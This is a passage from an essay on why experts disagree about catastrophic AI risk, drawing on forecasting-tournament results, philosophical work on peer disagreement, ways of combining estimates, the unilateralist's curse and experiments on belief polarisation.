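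Participants also disagreed about what rapid progress would mean. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' forecasts. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become extremely powerful, and others that people had managed to control it. Such a year would therefore show who was right about growth but leave much of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved.

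### Different views of the world

The remaining explanation is that the groups brought different general beliefs to the question, including different degrees of trust in theoretical arguments. Their responses to the crux about a theoretical solution to alignment offer some evidence of this. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would cut the worried group's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics may also have distrusted the experts who would judge whether the solution worked, since the worried group would choose them.

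The sceptics were more interested in demonstrations. Their estimates would rise roughly tenfold if AI systems killed growing numbers of people in separate incidents, or if an AI deliberately swung a democratic election. They considered both very unlikely by 2030. Sceptics like these are open to evidence, but it might come too late to be of much use.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that explicit argument may be only part of how people estimate catastrophic risk. The rest may come from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. The study's evidence cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

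Koçak and colleagues think the 2023 project supports their finding from podcasts that people disagree about AI mainly over causes and forecasts rather than morals. That means the dispute is about facts, but it does not explain why people who have heard the same arguments hold different beliefs about causes.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened. The first three rows are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

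| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them, so the combined factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65. Even so, someone who had relied on the superforecasters to predict the speed of AI progress should now rely on them less.

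The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so faster progress on benchmarks does not directly contradict their view of extinction risk. It does weaken their argument that dangerous AI will take much longer than experts expect.

On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters and the experts both expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Different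 experts answered the two sets of questions, so this is only weak evidence of a shared outlook, but it is a reason not to treat the experts' success on AI as proof of better judgment in general.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-run risk. The scores may also be too crude to show a modest one, because many of the 38 questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

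The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Several more years of results should make it easier to tell whether the experts' lead on AI was more than luck.

### Who moves after hearing the arguments

Participants in the 2023 project had often thought about AI for years, which may be why their views changed so little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a more mixed audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked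 questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. They estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
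| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if people respond to information. On this view, an argument gives someone a reason to change her estimate only if she hasn't already taken it into account, so long-standing experts can rationally keep their estimates after a debate. The result for experts rests on ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their estimates.

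Another result fits this explanation less well. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates for good, those who had heard them many times should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who read more also meet more counterarguments. The audience's interest in the subject may also hide the difference, because newcomers who choose to attend a talk with that title may already be unusually worried. And some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to. Kestin and Soares recognise most of these problems, and Soares was hardly a neutral observer of his own talk. (He is also one of the five alignment researchers in the crux question.)

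### Scientists who could run the experiment

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Scientists have used this method on other subjects, usually by designing an experiment that both sides accept as a fair test. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in such projects, and 29 replied, from 13 projects. About 34% of those who replied said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

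These scholars seem to have changed their minds more than the forecasters did, and they had experimental results to learn from. One described finding that a choice his or her own team had made in analysing its data had partly caused the conflict with the other side's model. Experts on extinction can rarely make such a discovery, because they have no experiment to reanalyse. Others learned that each theory holds under different conditions, so both sides had been partly right. Unlike a theory about how memory works, the question of whether humanity survives the century does not allow that kind of compromise.

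However, the survey probably makes these collaborations look more successful than they are. Everyone who replied had finished a project or was close to finishing one, and the figures depend on what people remembered or chose to report. The Forecasting Research Institute measured its participants' beliefs before and after, but nobody did this for the scholars in the survey.

The scholars also tended to judge the outcome in their own favour. When they said opinions had changed, they reported that both sides had moved equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. None said the results supported the opponent's view more than their own. Isch and colleagues suggest that scholars whose theories did badly may have been less likely to reply, or that these projects seldom produce a clear loser. They also say some scholars may have lost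 without realising it, even though they had helped design the test.

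## How much weight an equally able opponent deserves

Philosophers who study disagreement usually ask what a person should believe when she finds that an epistemic peer disagrees with her. A peer is someone as well informed as she is and as likely to be right on the question. Unlike Aumann, these philosophers don't assume that the two share a prior or that anything is common knowledge.

When Aumann's perfect reasoners compare estimates, they learn only about each other's evidence. Real people make mistakes, so if two peers have seen exactly the same evidence and reached different answers, there is a fair chance that at least one has reasoned badly, and neither can tell at first which one.

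### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an example that philosophers still argue about. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it equally. One of them works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, each is right about half the time. Neither is more tired or has had more to drink tonight. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two figures roughly equal probability. The view that a peer's disagreement calls for a substantial change of mind is known as the conciliatory view.

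He thinks the same about two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Each should move towards the other's estimate, even though forecasting takes more judgment than arithmetic.

Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should revise her view even though she may be right. He compares her to a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that somebody gave her a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate. The doctor should have a colleague check the dose even if she is in the 1% the drug doesn't affect, because she can't tell whether she is.

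In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) supports the conciliatory view with an argument about horse races. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of close finishes without learning the results. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% sure of her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that she was the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that she could learn this just by comparing her opinions with her friend's, so she should have been only 50% sure each time.

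Elga's rule also covers people who are not peers. When a person disagrees with someone, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been before thinking about the question, if told that they would disagree in those circumstances. If she knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would have been 80% sure beforehand that he would be the mistaken one in a disagreement on a hot day, then she should be 80% sure that he is mistaken when they do disagree on a hot day.

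Christensen's example of two doctors suggests that conciliation doesn't require uniqueness, the view that the evidence supports only one rational estimate. Permissivists deny uniqueness. The doctors have the same data about the same patient but favour different diagnoses, because one gives more weight to a diagnosis's simplicity and the other to how well it fits the symptoms. Even if both ways of weighing are reasonable, a doctor about to prescribe an excruciating treatment should ask whether her way leads to the correct diagnosis more often than her colleague's. If it doesn't, she has no reason to think it has led to the correct one this time. Christensen told the website 3:16 that he used to think conciliation and uniqueness were closely related but now considers them largely separate issues.

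### Reasons to stand firm

Philosophers who hold steadfast views think a person may sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, accepts that some people who reject his political views are as able and well informed as he is. He is inclined to think he has "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. Christensen replies that van Inwagen needs a reason to believe this other than the disagreement itself, since his opponents could claim an insight of their own.

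Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that if one peer has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, only the second has to revise her view. Christensen objects that this would let an ordinary diner stay fully confident that his share of the bill was $43 after 17 experts at arithmetic had all told him $45, if $43 happened to be correct.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defends what he calls the total evidence view, that a person should consider both the original evidence and the opinions able people have formed about it. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, adapts two of Kelly's examples. In the first, the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer correctly says 20%, the other says 80%, and they split the difference at 50%. Kelly objects that their conclusion then depends only on the two opinions and not on the evidence.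 In the second, the evidence again supports 20%, but the peers start at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that two people who have misread the evidence can become reasonable just by averaging their estimates.

Christensen agrees that the pair at 80% are not reasonable. Conciliation responds to one piece of evidence, the opponent's opinion, and can't repair earlier mistakes. In the other example, he distinguishes the peers from a bystander who reads the evidence correctly and then hears one peer say 20% and the other say 80%. The bystander should end up below 50%, because one opinion supports her reading and the other opposes it. But the peer who said 20% has only the 80% to consider, because she can't use her own opinion to check itself.

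Kelly is surely right that the original evidence affects which of the two opponents ends up with a reasonable belief. But his view is hard for them to apply, since each thinks they are the one who read the evidence correctly. It is more useful to an outsider who can assess the evidence for herself.

Another difficulty is that able philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believes in giving peers equal weight must become less sure of that view. Christensen had already accepted something like this, writing that if half the peers who read his paper carefully were unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to blame them, he should become less confident of its conclusions. This makes the view awkward to hold but doesn't show that it is false.

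### Judging an opponent without using the disputed reasoning

Christensen's version of conciliation rests on a principle he calls independence. A person deciding how far to trust somebody's opinion on a question shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion on it. Without some such rule, anyone could dismiss a whole profession by saying that its members must be unreliable because they got this question wrong.

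The principle still allows her to discount an opponent for other reasons. Suppose her friend says that each of them owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. She can keep her own answer because she has checked that it makes sense, her friend evidently hasn't checked his, and such a check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

Jennifer Lackey takes the intermediate position that the right response depends partly on how confident a person was entitled to be beforehand. She rejects independence because of cases like one Christensen discusses, in which a woman works out her share on paper and with a calculator, checks it several ways, and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been equally careful, announces $45. Most people think the woman should stay almost as confident in her answer. Her only reason for suspecting her friend seems to be her certainty that the answer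 is $43, which she cannot use under independence.

Lackey's own explanation relies on what she calls personal information. The woman knows that she isn't joking, lying or drunk, but she can't be as sure about her friend. After one mental calculation, this hardly matters, because an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation and either of them could have made it. After many careful checks, a slip is almost impossible, so a strange explanation such as one of these is probably true, and she can rule out more of them for herself than for her friend. Christensen accepts this explanation but thinks it is compatible with independence, since the woman could have worked out this reasoning before she saw the bill.

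This exception is little help to anyone estimating the risk of extinction. An expert may feel as sure of 0.12% as the woman is of $43, but no method of estimating that risk comes close to ruling out ordinary mistakes.

Independence faces a more serious problem when people disagree about nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that only those with foil hats can think straight. If a passer-by may not use any belief he disputes, she has almost nothing left to judge him by. If she also had to move towards his view unless she had independent reason to think herself more reliable, she would have to give up most of what she believes.

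Christensen therefore holds that the woman has to move toward the man's view only to the extent that she has good independent reason to think he is as reliable as she is, and she has hardly any. This avoids the absurd result, but it also means that the more two people disagree about, the less weight either may have to give the other's opinion.

### When the related questions are in dispute too

Elga reached a similar conclusion from his own rule. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the other questions they have discussed, which include whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be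 wrong about that too. She may think Beth is clever, honest and well informed, but she doesn't count her as a peer on this question, so Elga's rule doesn't require her to give Beth's view equal weight.

Forecasters of catastrophic risk can be in the same position. Suppose a sceptic expects the world to change slowly and distrusts long chains of argument, while a worried colleague expects sudden change and trusts such arguments more. The sceptic sets aside his own estimate of the risk and asks how likely she is to be right about it. He recalls that she expects explosive economic growth and rapid progress in robotics, thinks she is wrong about both, and concludes she is probably wrong about extinction too. She reasons the same way about him, so both follow Elga's rule and neither changes their estimate much.

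Each can discount the other's judgement only on grounds independent of the reasoning in dispute. The sceptic's low estimate rests partly on his distrust of long arguments, so he can't also use that distrust to show that his colleague is unreliable unless he has separate support for it, such as the record of long arguments in other fields. His colleague likewise can't discount the sceptic just for expecting slow change.

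Elga's conclusion also depends on how deep the disagreement goes. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, he thinks each should give the other's view significant weight. The two groups in the 2023 project on AI were perhaps closer to this case. They largely agreed about how capable AI will become by 2100, so they had some common ground from which to judge each other's ability. By Elga's standard, they probably should have given each other's views more weight than they did.

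#### Whether this lets each side favour itself

Elga considers the objection that he is advising people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He answers that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his rule concerns only how much the bare fact of disagreement should count. He adds that the rule would often require people to change their views much more than they do now, since few of us disagree with our friends about every related question.

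A sharper objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions, and should instead treat the whole cluster as one large dispute with Beth and ask who is more likely to be right about it. Elga replies that this question has no answer. Once Ann sets aside her views on souls, rights and the treatment of infants, too little of her outlook remains for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment. Her opinion of Beth's mathematics doesn't help, because she has also set aside her views about which abilities make someone good at ethics.

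Christensen isn't sure that this is right. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which may be enough for a rough assessment. He also points out that disagreements widen gradually, so it would be strange if Ann had a definite opinion of Beth up to some point and none after it. On his version of the rule, the pressure on Ann to revise her view weakens as the area of disagreement grows.

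Ann's reasoning also closely resembles the reasoning Elga called absurd in the horse race case. She has compared her opinions with Beth's on several questions, assumed that Beth made most of the mistakes, and concluded that Beth is the worse judge. Elga's defence is that the friends at the races began by counting each other as equals, while Ann never had a neutral starting point from which to count Beth as one. This makes Ann consistent, but it gives an onlooker no reason to think she is right, since Beth is equally consistent. If Ann can add only that her views seem correct to her, she is relying on something close to the self-favouring prior that Cowen and Hanson describe. Elga notes that his idea of an opinion "prior" to the dispute resembles Hanson's pre-priors.

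Repeated disagreement can be a sign that one person is unreliable, as Christensen shows with an example about almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of their entries, and the other 1%, from a bad publisher, are right about only 1% of theirs. A woman knows that her almanac came from a good publisher, but a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one fact. She should become much less sure of that fact. If the two almanacs contradict each other on 17 facts in a row, however, one of them is almost certainly from the bad publisher. She knows it isn't hers, so she should go back to trusting her almanac, even on the first fact.

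Her reasoning works because she knows who published her almanac. An expert who disagrees with another about a list of questions would need equally good evidence, from outside the dispute, that the fault is not his own. When both experts have good qualifications and similar forecasting records, neither has such evidence.

### Whether a track record can show who is a peer

The restaurant bill and the weather forecasts are easy cases because the people involved have track records. Kelly notes that track records are much easier to get in some fields than in others, and contrasts weather forecasting with metaphysics. Catastrophic risk is in between, because forecasters have track records, but only on questions about the near future.

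A short record can show that a forecaster is incompetent, but it can't show which of two good forecasters is better, even when they are compared directly. Suppose two forecasters disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and one of them is right on 60. That result is only about 7.5 times as likely if she has a 60% chance of being right on each question as it is if they are equally good. If she is right on 23 out of 38, the factor is about 2.3.

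The forecasters would then have to decide how well short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. Elga notes that a person can be a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia, and a person may likewise be a peer on next year's elections but not on the next eighty years. Someone who expects the future to resemble the recent past has more reason to think that short-run skill carries over than someone who expects a sharp break. So people who disagree about how fast the world changes may also disagree about how much weight to give the track record. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

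The forecasting record still has some value. If two groups have forecast resolved questions about equally well, neither can claim to be better at forecasting in general. Each has to explain why it should be better at this particular question, using reasons that don't depend on the disputed argument.

### Two ways to split the difference

Two forecasters who accept each other as peers still have to decide what the middle is. Weatherson describes the equal weight view as moving to a probability halfway between the two, and Kelly says that on this view an agnostic at 50% and an atheist at 10% should both move to 30%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds would give 25%, which is not very different. But for forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the halfway point is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, the same two figures that came up in connection with Hanson's pre-priors.

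Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities makes sense for someone who thinks that one of them has the right figure and that each is equally likely to be right. Taking the geometric mean of their odds makes more sense for someone who thinks that both have misjudged the strength of the evidence by some factor, and that each is as likely to have made the odds ten times too high as ten times too low.

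The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters accept a finding that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. With the geometric mean, they get about 15% whether they combine their estimates before or after updating on the finding. With the average, they get 53% if they combine first and 36% if they combine afterwards. The order matters for the average because the worried forecaster gave the finding a higher probability than the sceptic did, so the finding is also evidence that her figure is right. Her weight should rise from 50% to about 73%, which gives 53% in either order. Anyone who uses the average therefore has to keep revising the weights.

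Very low estimates expose a weakness in both the average and the geometric mean. In one pair from the 2023 project, one person put the risk at 30% and the other, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion. Their average is 15%, and it would hardly change if the sceptic had said one in a thousand. Their geometric mean is about 0.002%, so one extremely confident person almost decides the result. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice unless there is reason to believe that the sceptic can tell one in a billion from one in a thousand.

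Forecasters who don't regard each other as full equals can use unequal weights. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% but gives his opponent's figure of 20% a 10% chance of being right, his estimate should rise to about 2.1%. If she gives his figure the same 10% chance, her estimate should fall only to about 18%. By this reasoning, the sceptic can stay near 0.12% only if he is more than 99% sure that her figure is wrong.

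Elga and Christensen say that giving a peer equal weight doesn't always mean averaging the two opinions. Christensen imagines someone who is 92% sure of a claim, after allowing for the chance that she made a mistake, and who then learns that a peer is 91% sure. She should become more confident, not slightly less, because the peer's answer suggests that she didn't make a mistake.

How much an analyst should change her estimate after hearing a peer's depends on whether he reached his independently. Suppose two analysts both start at 1% for some kind of pandemic, and each finds a separate piece of evidence and moves to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so the two together multiply the odds by about 27, and the combined estimate is about 22%. If both analysts had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and they should stay at 5%.

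This is why opinions copied from a shared source shouldn't count twice. In the almanac example, Christensen specifies that no two almanacs are copies of the same book, because a second copy would repeat any error in the first. Elga accepts that 99 peers who have judged a question independently should outweigh one person's careful judgment. But if four experts took their 20% from the same essay and a fifth says 0.12%, a simple average gives 16%, while counting the four as one source gives 10%. The right figure is probably in between, since each of the four could have rejected the essay after reading it. Members of a camp who trained together and read the same authors also count for less than the same number of independent experts, whether they are sceptical or worried.

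### Acting together without agreeing

People who can't agree on a probability may still have to decide who may act on their own estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the example of scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing could help people develop defences, but it could also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

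When several scientists all want what is best for everyone but any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides. In a simple model, publishing has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it, and each scientist's estimate of that value is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. One scientist acting alone would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four scientists and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is biased, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to it.

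Without communicating, each person can ask what a step's value is likely to be if everyone else has considered the same step and decided against it, which is one remedy. In a version of the model where a step's value is as likely to be positive as negative, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only if they estimate it at about 1 or more.

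Another remedy is to let the group decide, for example by majority vote. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A sceptic can keep believing that the risk is 0.12% but refrain from a step that most of his peers think too dangerous. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

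A vote on whether to take a possibly dangerous step can be biased if only people able to take it are allowed to vote. People who thought it dangerous may never have tried to acquire the ability, so the voters will tend to be those who think it safe. But widening the vote raises the question of whether to include everyone competent to judge the step or everyone it would affect.

The same problem can also make a group too cautious. If every member has a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do, the most pessimistic one can block an action that would benefit everyone. So the argument supports shared decisions rather than caution in general.

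Critics can point to people who did good by acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* suggests that we may remember such successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported him. Such successes are also a weaker argument for letting one person risk a catastrophe, because nobody could undo the result if that person were wrong.

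## How to tell motivated belief from a different prior

When two experts keep disagreeing about the risk of a catastrophe, their estimates alone don't show why. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one of them can be true of the same person:

- **Lying.** He says something he doesn't believe.
- **Motivated reasoning.** He believes what he says, but partly because the belief is welcome or useful to him.
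- **A self-favouring prior.** He assumes without evidence that he reasons better than the people who disagree with him.
- **A topic prior.** He started from a different general belief about the subject, such as that the world usually changes slowly.

To tell these apart, an outsider has to look at what else the expert says and does.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Lying | Motivated reasoning | Self-favouring prior | Topic prior |
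|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Differ from public ones | Match public ones | Match public ones | Match public ones |
| Bets | Avoids betting at his stated odds | Will bet, perhaps less willingly as the stakes rise | Will bet against equally able people on many subjects | Will bet on this subject and related ones |
| Personal conduct | Fits his private belief | Mostly fits his stated belief | Fits his stated belief | Fits his stated belief |
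| Payment for accuracy | His stated figure changes at once | His figure may move part of the way | Little change | No change |
| Direction of revision | Follows his audience or his interest | Drifts towards the welcome answer | Too little movement towards other people's estimates | No drift that he could have predicted |

Lying should be the easiest to detect, because a liar's private belief differs from his public one. Motivated belief, a self-favouring prior and a topic prior are all sincere, so searching an expert's letters will not tell them apart. Comparing an expert's views on several subjects helps to distinguish the two kinds of prior. An expert who expects slow change will take a predictable side on AI and robotics but has no reason to distrust an equally good colleague's arithmetic, while one who simply trusts himself more will do so on every subject.

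Bets and conduct are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. Nobody can collect on extinction, so experts would have to bet on some earlier event, and they might agree about that event. Many people also refuse to gamble on anything. Someone who gives civilisation a 20% chance of ending by 2100 can consistently pay into a pension, because by their own estimate they will probably need it.

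Paying people for accuracy has shown that some don't mean what they say. In *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, Jakesch, Koren and Evtushenko asked 400 people in the United States how far they trusted various news claims, and used financial incentives to test whether the answers were sincere. Answers depended mostly on whether a claim suited the person's politics, and much less on which outlet it seemed to come from. Some of this was what the researchers call expressive responding, in which people show which side they are on rather than report what they believe, and it was clearest among right-leaning participants. Surveys that give experts no incentive to answer accurately could have the same problem.

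### Why opposite reactions to the same evidence don't prove bias

People who read the same evidence and move further apart can seem biased. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each group became more convinced of its existing view on deterrence. Ross later co-wrote that this conflicted with "any normative strategy imaginable" for learning from evidence.

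*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In its simplest example, Smith and Jones have left an unfinished game of chess in a common room. Alice and Bob, who have no favourite, glance at the board and correctly judge that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

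Two rational people can move apart on the same evidence whenever that evidence also depends on some further fact about which they have different priors. If the evidence depends only on the claim itself, and they agree about how, they must move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues generated thousands of random cases in which a further fact affected the evidence, and rational people moved apart in between 5% and 12% of them, so the chess game is not an isolated example.

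They applied the same idea to the death penalty. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that it deters crime, but also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both assume that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct conclusion if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because of their bias. The chance that two studies will conflict is then 18% if the experts are right and 50% if they are wrong. So when Alice and Bob see two conflicting studies, both become more confident that the experts are wrong. Since each thinks the experts probably disagree with them, Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

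Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants reasoned this way. The same is true of studies where a motive seems more obvious. In one, heavy coffee drinkers and abstainers read two studies, one linking coffee to a disease and one finding no link. The abstainers became more convinced of the link, while the coffee drinkers did not change their minds. The coffee drinkers may have been protecting their habit, but the two groups may also have started with different beliefs about which kind of study to trust.

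A study of nuclear power is closer to disputes about catastrophe. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each group became more certain of its view. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have thought breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them, while the opponents may have thought a safe plant doesn't break down. An expert with either belief could become more certain after reading the description without wanting nuclear power to be safe or unsafe.

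#### An experiment with invented diseases

To test whether people follow this logic, Jern and colleagues ran an experiment in which nobody could have a motive to favor one answer. They asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

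Whether contradictory results should make a person more or less certain depends on the chart. Suppose a doctor gives the four diseases these probabilities:

| | Before the tests | After one test indicates L1 and another Y1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | 9% |
| L2 | 30% | 8% |
| Y1 | 40% | 76% |
| Y2 | 25% | 7% |
| Class Y (Y1 or Y2) | 65% | 82% |

The tests can't both be right, and Y1 was already much more common than L1, so the doctor should doubt the test that indicated L1 and become more confident in class Y. This assumes that a test identifies the right disease 70% of the time. If the tests had indicated L2 and Y2 instead, she should have become less confident in class Y.

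Participants' reactions shifted in the right direction compared with those of a control group, whose test results named only the two classes. When participants should have become more certain, 43% did, compared with 22% of the control group. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. These figures come from participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be right. Among those who did not, the most common response was to become less certain, even when they should have become more certain. Jern and colleagues call their support for the theory qualified. The experiment also shows that people often misread evidence when they have nothing to gain by doing so, so a mistake in an expert's reasoning isn't enough to show a motive.

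### From a predictable gap to a predictable drift

Cowen and Hanson note that people in both laboratory experiments and ordinary arguments can easily predict which side will give the higher estimate next. If the agreement theorem's other conditions hold, two sides that disagree this predictably cannot have a common prior.

Predictable disagreement doesn't show whether a belief is motivated. In the standard model, people with different priors know each other's priors, so they also know in advance how they will disagree. A sceptic may correctly predict that a worried colleague will still be worried next year, but he would see the same thing whether she had a different prior or was deceiving herself.

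A better test is to look at one person's own revisions, because the test doesn't require her to share anyone else's prior. Her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before Alice sees the two studies of the death penalty, for example, she can work out what each result would do to her 80%:

| Result | Chance, according to Alice | Her estimate afterwards |
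|---|---|---|
| Both studies find that it deters | 30% | 96% |
| The studies conflict | 40% | 88% |
| Both studies find that it doesn't | 30% | 54% |

The weighted average of the last column is 80%. Alice can become more confident after conflicting studies, but only because she would have lost a lot of confidence if both had contradicted her view. If she expected to become more confident on average, she should already be more confident. And if she knew that the experimenters would show her one study of each kind whatever the truth was, she would learn nothing from the conflict and should stay at 80%.

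Statisticians call this the martingale property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most rational accounts of polarisation miss the property's importance. They explain why people who see the same evidence may grow further apart in their opinions, but not why we can often predict which way someone's opinions will shift. People who join a political community, for instance, tend to adopt more of its opinions.

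#### Why drift is hard to detect

The rule is about averages, which can mislead when a danger is rare. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance of a nuclear war this year. If half the year passes peacefully, she should lower her estimate for the whole year to about 0.5%. By her own estimate, there is a 99.5% chance that she will make this revision. The 0.5% chance that a war starts first, which would raise her estimate to 100%, balances it exactly. So we should expect a rational person to make a long series of small downward revisions while the catastrophe she fears hasn't happened. To tell whether she revises downwards too often, we would need a record of her estimates for many different dangers, some of which did occur.

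Shared news also makes it harder to interpret revisions that all go in the same direction. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 project on AI lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. If the six revisions had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going in the same direction would have been about 3%. But three of the six participants cited the same change in public attitudes, so those three revisions were not independent.

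Even a real drift in someone's estimates can have an innocent cause. Someone who reacts too slowly to evidence might see enough to justify moving from 20% to 40%, but take a year to get there in small steps. Her estimates drift towards what the evidence supports, whether or not she likes the answer. Motivated reasoning should produce drift towards the answer she prefers, across many questions and even when the evidence points the other way. An expert can also apply the test to herself by asking, before she reads the next paper from her own camp, which way she expects it to move her estimate.

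### Experiments that separate the causes

In the laboratory, researchers can control what people start out believing and what they stand to gain. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, gave 48 students the same prior and no reason to prefer one answer to another. The students bet on which of two groups an urn came from. Each urn had two compartments, and its group depended on both:

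| | Mostly white balls | Mostly black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly green balls | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Mostly red balls | Group 2 | Group 1 |

"Mostly" meant three balls out of four. Each student first saw one private draw from the compartment with green and red balls. They could learn nothing about the group from this draw unless they also knew about the other compartment. In half of the games, everyone then watched 14 public draws from the compartment with white and black balls.

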